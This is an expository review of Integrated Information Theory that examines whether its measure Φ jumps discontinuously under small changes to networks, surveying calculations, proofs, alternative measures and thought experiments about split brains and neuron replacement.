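Most of these changes cut Φ by more than half, and two kinds of change to the majority network cut it by more than 90%. The oddest result is in the bottom row, where turning one majority node into a minority node, which reverses its output, raised Φ to 13.0. Turning it into a NOR node lowered Φ to 0.4, even though a NOR node, which is ON only when all its inputs are OFF, still agrees with a majority node some of the time. The size of a change to a node's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its effect on Φ.

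The test shows that Φ is very sensitive to the smallest possible changes to networks of this kind, whose nodes follow their rules without error. It does not show a discontinuity, because each comparison is between two separate networks with nothing in between. Φ might fall from 10.7 to 2.6 smoothly, in one drop, or in several.

The result also reflects a selection effect. Schwitzgebel noticed that five nodes connected more or less at random usually have a Φ between 0 and 1, so he was starting from networks with unusually high scores. Randomly altering such a network will usually lower its score, whatever the measure. This weakens the result as a description of networks in general, but it is a weaker defense of the theory than one might expect, because if Φ is the quantity of consciousness, a waking human brain must also have an unusually high score.

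He limited his claim to five-node systems, but he did not assume that Φ would be steadier in brains just because they are larger. If Φ were like entropy, which adds up small contributions from many elements, it would probably become steadier as systems grew, but he thought Φ depended too heavily on thresholds for that.

One reader of Schwitzgebel's post would have expected small systems to behave like this, because integration measures record how much cutting a system in two disrupts it. Another suggested that living brains have redundant connections, and that instability might even be good, since brains seem to operate close to chaos. Schwitzgebel answered that redundancy can sometimes lower Φ a great deal. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues that supports him, a six-unit network in which one unit has redundant inputs from the others and redundant outputs to them breaks up into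 one two-unit complex and four single-unit complexes. Redundant connections may protect a brain's function without protecting its Φ. A third reader proposed testing larger networks with approximations, but noted that a defender could dismiss the results as not measuring the real Φ.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test systematically under IIT 4.0. The closest analysis is by Albantakis and colleagues, who examined a five-unit network in three conditions. With units A, B and E ON, the network is a complex with 23 distinctions, 13,740 relations and a Φ of 22.26. When E is OFF instead, the network still has 23 distinctions but fewer relations, so Φ is somewhat lower. When E is *stuck* OFF, so that nothing can turn it ON, the complex shrinks to the other four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35, which is 85% lower than in the first condition.

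That last figure is close to what Schwitzgebel found when he deleted a node, but the change of state had a far milder effect than in either of his networks. Albantakis and colleagues treat the contrast as a prediction of the theory, which they take to imply that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could still fire and contributes nothing if it can't. They accept that a minor change to a system can accompany a major change in its structure of distinctions and relations, but say that changing one unit's state will typically have less extreme effects in larger systems.

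The copying pair's Φ stays at 4 when one unit switches OFF and falls to 0 when the pair loses a connection. If one unit inverts the other's previous state instead of copying it, Φ falls to 2, by hand calculation with the 2023 formulas. Each unit's cause and effect still lie in the other unit, but now in opposite states, so no relation binds them.

So the newer measure still responds sharply to some single changes. How common these large responses are in networks of five or six units under IIT 4.0 is an open question that researchers could answer with existing software.

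### One network with 83 values

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, raise the more basic difficulty that IIT 3.0 does not give a single value of Φ for many networks. Their main example has two units, both currently OFF. Unit A is an AND gate, which turns ON only if both units were ON, and unit B is an OR gate, which turns ON if at least one of them was.

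To find the cause of A's being OFF, one compares three candidate purviews: A's past state, B's past state, and the past state of both together. The theory says to take the candidate with the most integrated information, but all three have exactly 1/6. If only the number 1/6 went forward into the rest of the calculation, the tie would be harmless. IIT 3.0 also carries forward a probability distribution over past states, and that differs from one candidate to the next:

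| Purview chosen as A's cause | OFF-OFF | OFF-ON | ON-OFF | ON-ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Hanson and Walker consider a simplified case in which A is the only distinction, and calculate its distance from a structure with no distinctions. The distance is 5/36 if A's cause and effect each cover both units, and 5/72 if they cover A alone. IIT 3.0 does not specify which of the two to use.

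If one subset of units has three tied causes and another has two, the system has six equally legitimate structures. The same multiplication happens for every cut version of the system that it is compared with. Hanson and Walker wrote a program that tries every way of resolving the ties. For the AND-OR pair, it found 83 different values of Φ, including zero, so the theory implied both that the pair was conscious and that it wasn't. PyPhi, the standard software for these calculations, reports only one value, 0.09, because it chooses the largest of the tied purviews and, if several are equally large, the first on its list.

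The program gave similar results for networks in published papers. Out of ten systems, only the copying pair had a unique Φ. A three-node model of the cell cycle in fission yeast had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, but the original paper had reported only one, 0.09. For three of the ten systems, the possible values included both zero and positive numbers. Always taking the largest purview gave a unique Φ for each of the ten, but Hanson and Walker attribute this to the two-input gates that most of them use. With three majority gates of three inputs each, the largest purviews tie, and Φ again has multiple possible values.

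Hanson and Walker found ties, but they did not alter any of the networks to test whether Φ also jumps there. A slight change to a network will usually break a tie, and different slight changes can break it in favour of different purviews. If those purviews lead to clearly different values of Φ, then Φ jumps at the tied network no matter which value it is assigned there. The list of 83 values therefore suggests that Φ jumps at or near the AND-OR pair, although slight changes may not produce all 83.

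Hanson and Walker also argue that ties get worse as systems grow. For a system with n states, they count n! purviews and at most n⁴ possible values of integrated information, so many purviews in a large system would have to share a value. The second count looks much too low. It assumes that there are at most n² ways to divide n equal units of probability among n states, but for four states there are 35 ways, more than the supposed maximum of 16. Each of the n units can go to any of n states, so the proper upper limit is nⁿ, and with that limit the argument no longer shows that there must be ties. Larger systems may still have many ties, particularly if the systems are symmetric.

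When purviews tie, IIT 4.0 selects whichever gives the whole system the highest Φ, so only one value of Φ remains. Two different structures could still share that value, but Albantakis and colleagues say in their preprint that in highly symmetric systems such structures would generally be identical from the system's own point of view.

IIT 4.0 gives a definite result for the AND-OR pair, which IIT 3.0 left undecided, without needing the tie-breaking rule. A hand calculation with the 2023 formulas gives the pair a φ_s of zero, because cutting the connection from B to A makes no difference to the effect. The AND gate, A, is OFF and has itself as an input, so it stays OFF whatever B does. The OR gate, B, keeps its own state as long as A is OFF, so it is a complex by itself, with a φ_s of 1 and a Φ of 2.

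### A ring with a proof

Mayeux studied a ring, closely related to the Rule 90 network, in which each unit applies the odd-number rule to itself and the next two units. Unlike the other results in this section, his hold for infinitely many sizes of network. He and several language-model assistants wrote the proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions.

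The first theorem, that the ring is a complex if its size N is at least 8 and not a multiple of three, holds in every state. The second concerns the state with all units ON and gives a lower bound on Φ:

$$\Phi\ \ge\ 2^{\lfloor N^2/8\rfloor}\cdot\frac{2^{-N}}{2N}-1$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For 11 units or fewer, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. It is 8.8 at 13 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ at 40. It grows this fast because every run of three or more neighbouring units forms a distinction. The number of runs that share a given unit grows with the square of N, and every group of two or more of those runs forms a relation.

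Mayeux remarks that small changes in wiring can make integrated information jump. He doesn't state this as a theorem or test the effect of altering the ring, but his lemmas about cuts are enough to work out how near the ring is to a jump.

They rest on a convenient property of the odd-number rule. If a unit loses even one of its inputs to noise, its next state becomes completely random. Each unit that a cut damages in this way therefore costs exactly 1 ibit, and the raw loss from a cut is just the number of damaged units. For eight units, all ON, the lowest ratios of this loss to N(θ), the number of connections that a cut could sever, are:

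| Units damaged (raw loss in ibits) | Largest N(θ) for such a cut | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 38 | 0.105 |

The first three rows agree with the limits in Mayeux's lemmas, and the fourth is a hand calculation. With the units numbered 1 to 8, each taking input from the two after it, the cut severs the outputs of the block 1–3, the inputs of 4 and 5 separately, and both the inputs and outputs of the block 6–8. Mayeux's proof uses a slightly different cut into three arcs. Its ratio is at most 0.111, which is already lower than that of every cut that damages three units or fewer. His theorem as printed states that φ_s is above 4 for the whole ring, but the proof gives *at least* 4, and with eight units it is exactly 4. The whole ring still has the highest φ_s, because he shows that every smaller set stays below 4.

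From the first row to the last, the raw loss quadruples while the ratio falls by only about a quarter. A modest change in the ratios could therefore shift the minimum to a cut with a much smaller raw loss. Suppose that one unit follows its rule with probability r and otherwise takes the opposite state, while the other seven always follow theirs. The raw loss is now r log₂(2r) for the cut that isolates the unreliable unit, and r(3 + log₂(2r)) for the four-unit cut if the unreliable unit is one of the four. As r falls, the first loss shrinks proportionally much faster than the second, and the two ratios become equal at r ≈ 0.80. As r drops below that value, φ_s jumps from 2.94 to 0.54.

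Mayeux did not do this calculation, but it is an example of what he says can happen. The drop in φ_s may also affect whether the ring is conscious at all. Two of its units each have a φ_s of 1 by themselves in this condition. If single units can be complexes, as they can in the examples of Marshall and colleagues, the ring is no longer a complex once its φ_s falls to 0.54, because theirs is higher. (Under Mayeux's definitions, a single unit has a φ_s of zero.) The Φ that could be lost is more than a billion for the eight-unit ring when no unit errs, calculated from values that Mayeux measured for each distinction but did not prove.

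A rival could also overtake the ring by catching up with it. To exclude this in the unaltered ring, Mayeux proves that the φ_s of a smaller set S with |S| units can be no more than

$$\frac{4|S|}{|S|+1}$$

This upper limit is 3.5 for seven units, 3.8 for nineteen and 3.96 for ninety-nine, so in large rings the guaranteed margin below 4 is very small. If rivals came that close, a tiny change might be enough to put one of them ahead. The limit is probably loose, though, so the actual margin may be larger. For a set of seven units, one of Mayeux's lemmas provides a cut that damages a single unit and has an N(θ) of 12. If that is the minimum partition, the set's φ_s is at most 1, and the ring of eight leads by at least 3 ibits.

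Unlike Schwitzgebel's networks, the ring remains a complex whichever units are ON or OFF, because the first theorem covers every state. The bound on Φ applies only when all units are ON, so Φ may still vary a good deal from state to state.

Adding a unit is riskier. In a ring of eight, the state with all units ON can only have come from itself. In a ring of nine, it can also have come from any of the three states in which every third unit is ON. With four possible past states, the system specifies its cause with a probability of 1/4 instead of 1, which divides the loss on the cause side of every cut by four. Mayeux therefore has to exclude multiples of three, so his theorem doesn't establish whether a nine-unit ring is a complex.

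The result also depends on the version of the theory. Mayeux's ring is deterministic, so under the revision by Mayner and colleagues its φ_s would be zero and it would not be a complex at any size. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that a deterministic system can still respond strongly to cuts.

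## Large networks and smoother measures

Schwitzgebel wanted a proof that Φ is steadier in larger networks. The argument for this relies on averaging. The entropy of n independent units is the sum of their entropies, so if no unit contributes more than c, changing one unit changes the total by at most c. As n grows, this change becomes a negligible fraction of the total.

Φ is also a sum, over distinctions and relations, so the argument has some force. Take a ring of 1,000 units, all ON, in which each unit copies the one before it. Every copy is perfect except one, which has reliability q. Extending the earlier hand calculation for six units gives

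$$\Phi=1496+4q\log_2(2q)\qquad\text{for }q>\tfrac12$$

As q falls from 1 towards 1/2, Φ declines from 1,500 towards 1,496, or about a quarter of one per cent, as averaging predicts. At q = 1/2 the weak connection carries nothing, φ_s is zero, and the ring is no longer a complex, so Φ drops from 1,496 to zero. The same drop in the six-unit ring was from 5 to zero, so the jump gets larger as the ring grows.

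Averaging makes the sum more stable, but it doesn't stabilise the selection of the set of units to which the sum is assigned. That selection depends on φ_s, the loss across a single cut, and even in a large network this loss can depend on a single connection. Normalisation also still causes a jump in φ_s in large networks. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, from October 2026, proves that a cut severing one of a ring's connections has an N(θ) of at most n²/4, and that a cut severing two has at most 4n²/7. These limits imply that, in a large ring with one weak copy, the minimum partition changes at q ≈ 0.86, where φ_s drops from 1.52 to 0.67. In the three-unit ring, it dropped from 1.32 to 0.53.

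A defender can object that rings are unusually fragile because each unit has only one input. In a densely connected network, every cut severs many connections, and no single connection matters much. This is a better argument than averaging alone, but it depends on how the network is wired rather than on its size.

### Noise in every connection

The October 2026 study weakens all the connections together. Each of n units copies one other unit with reliability η, and all are ON. If the wiring forms a single cycle, φ_s under the 2026 revision of the theory is

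$$\varphi_s=\min\{\,2\eta^n\log_2(2\eta),\;-n\log_2\eta\,\}$$

The first expression is the loss across the minimum partition, which rises with reliability. The second measures how many alternatives the system leaves itself, which falls to zero as the copies become perfect. φ_s is therefore zero for both pure noise and perfect copying, with one peak in between:

| Units in the cycle | Reliability at the peak | φ_s at the peak |
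|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.943 |

The curve is continuous at its peak, but its slope changes abruptly there. As n grows, the peak's height approaches 1 ibit, and its distance from perfect reliability shrinks to about 0.69/n. The curve therefore gets steeper, making larger networks far more sensitive to a slight change that affects all their connections. By the formula, a cycle of 1,000 units has a φ_s of 0.73 when each copy is 99.9% reliable and less than 0.0001 when each is 99% reliable.

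Rewiring can reduce φ_s more than noise does. If two units in a single cycle exchange their inputs, the cycle splits into two smaller ones, and φ_s for the whole network falls to zero, however large the network is. Each smaller cycle may still be a complex. In a network of n units, only one in n of the ways to give each unit exactly one input and one output produces a single cycle.

The study also confirms that the 2023 tie rule still applies in the 2026 revision, which settles the earlier question about two equally unreliable copies. If two copies both have a reliability of 0.7 and one becomes very slightly less reliable, φ_s falls from 0.48 to 0.24. The curve for two units is smooth only if both connections change by exactly the same amount.

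### Critical points in very large networks

For a dense network, physics offers a way to calculate the limit of infinite size. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, used the kinetic Ising model, which physicists developed from a model of magnets. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and the more of the other units are +1, the more likely it is to be +1 at the next step. A number J sets the strength of this influence. In an infinite network where every unit influences every other equally, the average state m follows the rule

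$$m_{t+1}=\tanh(J\,m_t)$$

When J is at most 1, noise dominates and the average settles at zero. When J is above 1, most units settle at +1 or most settle at −1. J = 1 is a *critical point*, where a small change in connection strength changes the behaviour of the whole network.

Aguilera and Di Paolo simplified φ so that they could calculate it for large networks. They considered only effects, not causes, and let the network run for τ steps after a cut, with noise entering through the severed connections at every step. The minimum partition isolates one unit out of N, which multiplies the influence on the others by 1 − 1/N. Each unit's average state, m, then shifts by an amount proportional to 1/N, but N units shift, so the total shift stays finite as N grows. φ is half the rate at which m changes as the connections weaken, which physicists call a susceptibility.

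With unlimited time after the cut, Aguilera and Di Paolo found that just above the critical point

$$\varphi\approx\frac{\sqrt3\,(3-2J)}{4\sqrt{J^3(J-1)}}$$

This grows without limit as J approaches 1 from above. At or below J = 1, the average settles at zero with or without the cut, so φ is zero. Whether the change is a jump or a peak depends on how long the network runs. One can solve the update rule by hand for a limited number of steps, starting from the settled state:

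| J | φ after 10 steps | φ after 100 steps | φ with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0001 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 43 |
| 1.01 | 0.77 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For any fixed number of steps, φ returns to zero as J approaches 1 from above, so the measure is continuous and has a peak, but with unlimited time it jumps from zero to infinity. A finite network running for a fixed time has no jump, because its probabilities vary continuously with J and this version of φ is the minimum of the raw losses. The critical point therefore makes the measure very steep in large networks but doesn't make it discontinuous in any network that someone could build.

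Away from the critical point, φ stays bounded even in an infinite network. Aguilera and Di Paolo conclude that a system must stay near a critical point for its integration to keep growing with its size. If they are right, large size gives the least protection to the systems with the most integrated information, because φ responds most strongly to small changes in the connections near a critical point. This is less of a problem in one of their models, a network of two mutually inhibiting regions tuned to its surroundings. Its φ diverged over a range of outside influence, with coupling strengths from about −1.21 to 1.21, rather than at a single point.

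Even in a large network, one system can overtake another as the one with the highest φ. In another of their models, a region A influences itself with strength J_r, and A and its environment E influence each other with strength J_c. Near the critical point, φ is proportional to J_r for A alone and to J_c² for A and E together. A alone has the higher value when J_c is 0.8, and the combined system does when J_c is 1.2. The switch happens at J_c = 1, where the two values are equal, so the highest φ does not jump there, though the Φ of the system that has it could.

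These results depend on how one treats the units outside the set under study. Aguilera and Di Paolo let them operate normally. When they instead held the outside units in their present state, as IIT 4.0 does when calculating effects, φ for any part of the network fell to zero at the critical point.

Even in an infinite network, what happens at the transition depends on the measure. Citton and Caticha (2023), in *Integrated Information, a Complexity Measure for optimal partitions*, studied a closely related infinite Ising model using "geometric" integrated information, which is the smallest distance between the network's actual statistics and those of any network without influences between the parts. They divided it by the number of units and took the *largest* value over all partitions, whereas IIT uses the partition across which integration is weakest. Their measure is zero in the disordered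 phase. According to their formula, it then rises from zero in proportion to the distance past the critical point, so its graph has a corner there but no jump or peak.

### Six measures on the same networks

Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) classifies measures by how they split the system, which probability distributions they compare and how they measure the difference. These choices have 5, 12 and 7 options respectively, which gives 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties reduces them to a handful.

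Most practical measures replace IIT's interventions with observation, using how often each state occurs in a recording of the system. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015) took this approach in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, with a measure called Φ*. It is how well one can infer the system's past from its present, minus how well one can do so while pretending that the parts are independent. They designed it so that integrated information would never be negative and never exceed the information in the whole system, two requirements that earlier practical measures had failed.

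*Measuring Integrated Information* compares six such measures on networks whose units take continuous values. In these networks, each unit's next value is a weighted sum of the present values plus random noise. In the smallest, two units influence themselves and each other equally, and the researchers varied the correlation between the noise inputs to the two units from none to nearly complete. The six measures responded as follows:

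- Whole-minus-sum information, the information that the whole carries about its past minus what the parts carry separately, falls and becomes negative.
- Stochastic interaction, the uncertainty that one gains by treating the parts separately, grows without limit.
- Integrated synergy, the information available only from the parts taken together, falls to zero.
- Φ* falls to zero.
- Causal density, the average flow of information between pairs of units, falls to zero.
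- Geometric integrated information stays the same.

Whole-minus-sum information can be negative because it subtracts information the units share once for each unit. With every connection at 0.4, it is 0.12 bits when the noise inputs are independent and approaches −0.74 bits as they become identical. With identical noise, the units are copies of each other, so each predicts the future as well as the pair does, and the same information is subtracted twice.

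The researchers then compared six networks of eight units each. At one overall level of connection strength, a one-way ring scored highest on most of the measures, even against two networks that an algorithm had optimised for high integrated information. At a lower level, the optimised networks scored higher. No two measures agreed in all the tests. Smoothness is therefore a poor reason for preferring a measure, since several measures can respond smoothly to the same change while some rise and others fall.

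Some of the smoothness in these tests also comes from how the researchers cut the networks. They considered only even splits and used raw losses, because normalisation factors cause instabilities when parameters change continuously.

A measure can be discontinuous even when the system's states are continuous. Tajima and Kanai (2017), in *Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics*, proposed an index for systems with continuous states and no noise. It counts how many more dimensions of uncertainty about the past remain when one observes the parts separately instead of together. For two units that influence each other, observing both together usually narrows the past down to a few points, while observing them separately leaves a two-dimensional region, so the index is 2. For two disconnected units, it is 0. If the influence between the units gradually weakens,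 the index generally stays at 2 until the influence is gone and then drops to 0. Tajima and Kanai mention an extension to fractal dimensions, which needn't be whole numbers. The practical advantage of their index is that one can estimate it from recordings of only some of the units.

| Measure | Response to gradual change | What it gives up from IIT |
|---|---|---|
| φ in Aguilera and Di Paolo | peak with a fixed time limit, jump with unlimited time | causes, and the distinctions and relations that make up Φ |
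| Geometric information in Citton and Caticha | corner at the critical point | interventions, the present state, the search for the weakest link |
| Whole-minus-sum information | continuous in the two-unit network, sometimes negative | interventions, the present state, a lower limit of zero |
| Stochastic interaction | grows without limit as the noise inputs become identical | interventions, the present state, an upper limit set by the whole system's information |
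| Φ* and integrated synergy | fall steadily in the two-unit network | interventions, the present state, distinctions and relations |
| Causal density | falls steadily in the two-unit network | all of these, and the minimum partition |
| Index in Tajima and Kanai | jumps between whole numbers | the amount of information, as opposed to its dimension |

The loss of interventions has the largest effect on what these measures mean. Φ depends on which past states *could* have produced the present one, while a measure based on observed frequencies depends on which states usually came before it. A connection that has never made a difference still counts in IIT but doesn't show up in a recording. Most of these measures also average over the states that the system visits, so they can't rise or fall when a single unit switches. Averaging removes one of the instabilities that Schwitzgebel found, but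 it also means giving up the claim that Φ is the quantity of consciousness at a given moment. *Measuring Integrated Information* therefore warns against treating these measures as approximations to Φ.

### Why the question has no exact form for a brain

The theory doesn't yet define Φ for a brain, so we can't say how Φ itself behaves there. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, identified three gaps in IIT 3.0. One was that the theory compared probability distributions using a distance between states, and several distances are equally reasonable for states that aren't simply ON or OFF. IIT 4.0 no longer uses that distance, but Barrett and colleagues kept the other two gaps when they updated the critique in 2026.

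One of these involves continuous states. To calculate causes, IIT treats all past states as equally likely. This works for a finite set of states or a continuous range with fixed limits. But a neuron's membrane potential has no precise limits, and one can't spread probability evenly over an unbounded range. Dividing the voltages into a finite number of bands avoids the problem only if the theory includes a rule for choosing them. Even then, the measure's values might not stay bounded as the bands get finer.

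The remaining gap is that a transition probability matrix leaves out memory, because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step, when we record only whether it is above a threshold. A number just above the threshold has an even chance of still being above it after the next step, while a number further up is certain to be. The record "above" therefore doesn't fix the probability of the next record, which depends on how the number got there. Treating all starting values as equally likely doesn't help, because there are infinitely many.

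Brain activity has memory of this sort at many levels, from the currents through single ion channels to the electrical signals at the scalp. A system may have memory at some grains and not others, but the theory's search covers every grain, so one grain with memory is enough to leave the maximum undefined. Barrett and Mediano considered treating every possible past history, not just every possible last state, as equally likely. For some systems, including the random walk, the result doesn't converge as one includes more of the past. Kleiner and Tull had suggested working with entire future trajectories as well. Barrett and colleagues reply that one would still have to assign probabilities to the unknown present state of one part while calculating how another part evolves, and with memory the present state isn't enough.

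Any test of whether Φ is continuous requires a transition matrix, and there is no agreed matrix for a brain. Researchers can test Φ in a model brain made of discrete units without memory, but the result would apply only to the model. Neither side of the dispute can therefore show whether Φ jumps in a real brain.

### Fields instead of units

Barrett has proposed replacing IIT's units, which update in steps, with a continuous field. The most successful theories in physics, such as Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and general relativity, describe continuous fields. In a field version of IIT, consciousness would depend on the integrated information in a configuration of the electromagnetic field. Neurons would still matter because they produce the complex fields found in brains, but they wouldn't be the theory's basic units. A formula that applied directly to the field would not need to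 search over grains. If it used only the field's shape at an instant, it would also not depend on past or future states, which would avoid the problem of memory and the division by zero for unreachable states.

No such formula exists yet. Barrett and Mediano point out that it would have to define where one conscious system ends and another begins, which requires a standard way to measure differences between field configurations. The formula would also move the theory away from its present basis in causes and effects. Barrett and Mediano reply that mechanisms would still matter, because only a complex set of them can produce a system with many complex configurations. But that makes mechanisms a precondition for consciousness, whereas IIT now identifies consciousness with cause-effect power itself. Barrett and colleagues add that even if a revision succeeded mathematically, its supporters would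 have to prove that no other formula fits the axioms.

A field theory wouldn't automatically remove the jumps either. If overlapping regions of the field still compete and only the winner is conscious, a slight change in the field could still move consciousness from one region to another. A formula based on topology, which Barrett and Mediano suggest as one possibility, might count features such as holes or separate pieces, and counts change in whole steps. Their other suggestion keeps discrete grains but borrows from Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a system is, which takes the highest value over all possible grains. With infinitely many grains, the highest value can jump even if each grain's value varies continuously. For example, let the k-th grain have a value of kt, capped at 1, where t is the strength of some connection. The highest value is then 0 when t = 0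 and 1 for any t above 0.

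## Thought experiments about sudden change

Because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, critics and defenders of IIT also argue from imagined cases. They suppose that a brain, or something around it, changes in small steps, and they work out what the theory implies at each step. Calculations on small networks showed that Φ can jump, and the imagined cases help readers judge whether it is believable that consciousness jumps with it.

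### Changed surroundings

Schwitzgebel's claim that an outside change could end a system's consciousness comes from an objection that he made to the exclusion postulate in 2014. In the terms of IIT 4.0, the argument runs as follows:

1. Of several overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φ_s is conscious.
2. A conscious system can belong to a larger set whose φ_s is almost as high as its own.
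3. A slight change among the outside units can put the larger set ahead without altering anything inside the system.
4. So a slight change outside a conscious system can end its consciousness, however much it had.

A change outside a system can leave its inside unchanged even when outside units act on the system. Suppose that a system S sends signals to a unit E, E sends signals to F, and F sends signals back to S. If the connection from E to F is the weakest part of this loop, it limits the φ_s of the larger set. Strengthening it raises that φ_s, while every connection within S and into S stays the same. The φ_s of S itself may shift a little, because the 2023 formulas use an inferred state of the outside units one step earlier. But the argument depends only on a change in the ranking of S and the larger set.

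Because sets now compete on φ_s rather than Φ, a rival set doesn't need an enormous Φ to displace a system that has one. A φ_s of 4.01 would be enough for a larger set containing Mayeux's eight-unit ring to displace the ring.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, had already given two more vivid versions. In one, a tiny conscious organism becomes part of someone's brain, and the person loses consciousness while talking and behaving exactly as before. The theory as it now stands doesn't imply this. The organism excludes only sets that overlap it, so the rest of the brain can still be a complex, probably with about the same φ_s as before, unless every well-integrated set in the brain must include the organism. A larger set that contains the whole brain is a more serious threat, because every part of the brain overlaps it.

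His other example is an election in California. Some eight million people vote on about 25 questions, and the count combines their votes within a day. If the electorate integrated more information than a voter's brain does, the voters would lose consciousness. Because the threshold is sharp, a single extra vote would be enough to cross it. But counting is a feed-forward process in which the totals don't affect the votes, so the electorate's φ_s is zero. (This reply wouldn't apply to an election in which people watched the running totals and voted accordingly.) One reader suggested that a mind working over a day could coexist with minds working over milliseconds, but he withdrew the suggestion after rereading Tononi, because exclusion applies across time scales too.

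Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, consider two people in conversation. The two people together form a system with a Φ above zero, but Tononi and Koch expect it to be much lower than the Φ of either brain, so there are two minds and no third. They haven't calculated this, but it is plausible because speech carries far less information than the connections within a brain.

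The answer makes it unlikely that anyone has lost consciousness because of a conversation, but the argument's conclusion is only that such a loss is possible, and it establishes that. A defender therefore has to accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. Whether the conclusion also contradicts the theory's axiom of intrinsicality is a separate question. The defender can add that the larger set is conscious afterwards. But the person within that set goes on describing a private view of the world that, according to the theory, no longer belongs to anyone in particular.

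### Joining two brains and dividing one

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) modelled it with two groups of units joined by "callosal" connections. Cutting these connections replaced the model's one main complex with two smaller ones.

What happens in between is the subject of a prediction that Tononi and Koch made in their 2014 preprint, *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, and kept in the published paper. If the fibres gradually became less effective, there would be a moment at which a minimal change in the traffic across them caused "an all-or-none change in consciousness". One experience would suddenly become two. The argument has three steps:

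1. In an intact brain, the whole has more integrated information than either hemisphere. With the callosum cut, each hemisphere has more than the whole.
2. So at some point while the fibres weaken, the ranking reverses.
3. Only the winner of the ranking is conscious, so at that point one mind gives way to two.

A network of four units behaves like this. A and B form the left pair, C and D the right. A copies B with probability 1 − x and D with probability x, and the other units follow the same pattern, each copying its own partner or its partner's counterpart across the divide. All four are ON. At x = 0 these are two separate copying pairs. As x grows, they influence each other more. The minimum partition of the four-unit set severs everything between the pairs, and the 2023 formulas give

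$$\varphi_s(ABCD)=\frac{-4\log_2(1-x/2)}{\big(1+2x(1-x)\big)^2}$$

The numerator is the loss from severing the links. The denominator reflects uncertainty about the past, since with mixed influences more than one past state could have led to all four units being ON. This table, also worked out by hand, compares the whole with the pairs:

| Influence x across the divide | φ_s of each pair | φ_s of all four units | Complexes |
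|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | two |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.35 | two |
| 0.40 | 0.605 | 0.588 | two |
| 0.41 | 0.586 | 0.601 | one |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.74 | one |

The merger takes place at x ≈ 0.405, where no set of three units comes close to having the highest φ_s. Both values of φ_s change smoothly throughout, but the number of complexes jumps from two to one. This is a true discontinuity because x can vary continuously. The split that Tononi and Koch predict would also be a true discontinuity, since they imagine weakening the fibres gradually, not cutting them one by one.

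Their wording places the split at the point where the φ_s of the whole falls below that of both the left and the right hemisphere. If the hemispheres are unequal, the split comes earlier under IIT 4.0, because the whole stops being a complex as soon as the stronger hemisphere's φ_s exceeds its own. The stronger hemisphere's units are then removed from the search, so the weaker hemisphere can form its own complex even if its φ_s is still below that of the whole.

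Koch also runs the experiment in reverse, imagining in an interview published by Mind Matters (2025) that his brain is connected to his interviewer's. At first he would still be himself but would see what the interviewer saw, much as in virtual reality. Once the number of fibres passed a threshold, both men would disappear and a single mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would replace them. GeekWire, a technology news site, quotes a similar passage from his book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, where he describes the merger as the death of both people and the birth of someone new.

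Koch expects each person's experience to change gradually but the number of people to change suddenly. The brain signals are almost the same just before and just after the threshold, so what the two mouths say should be too. If Koch is right, two people could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence without interrupting it.

Only part of this discontinuity comes from exclusion, as Tononi's earlier rule shows. Until about 2009, as Schwitzgebel describes it, a set of units was not conscious if it was part of a larger set with a higher Φ, but it could be conscious if it contained a smaller set with a higher Φ. Tononi's divided model of 2004 accordingly had a third complex, with a very low Φ, that covered both hemispheres and a shared source of input. Under that rule, the original mind would fade as the callosum weakened, and two strong new minds would suddenly appear alongside it at the crossing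 point. Exclusion makes the original mind end suddenly at that point too. If every integrated set were conscious, neither jump would occur, but each brain would contain a vast number of overlapping minds, including one for nearly every way of leaving out a neuron.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, used gradual change to argue that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. The argument is a reductio:

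1. Suppose that the all-silicon brain at the end has no experience.
2. Then experience either vanished at one replacement or faded over many.
3. If it vanished at one replacement, the laws of nature contain a brute discontinuity unlike any found elsewhere.
4. If it faded, there was a stage at which a rational, attentive person saw a washed-out pink and sincerely reported bright red.
5. Both are very implausible, so the all-silicon brain has the same experience as the original.

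Chalmers adds that one could carry out the replacement within a single neuron, a few molecules at a time. This makes the change nearly continuous, which answers the objection that swapping an entire neuron isn't a small change. If experience still vanished suddenly, replacing just a few molecules would have eliminated it entirely.

IIT's implications here depend on the chips. If each chip is a separate physical unit with the same connections and response probabilities as the neuron it replaced, the transition matrix at the level of neurons stays the same throughout, and so do φ_s and Φ at that grain. IIT would then imply the same result that Chalmers argues for, as long as that grain still has the highest φ_s. But a chip made of many transistors counts as one unit only if it is more integrated as a whole than any of its parts. Otherwise, the complex loses a unit when the chip replaces the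 neuron, even though the neighbouring neurons receive exactly the same signals as before.

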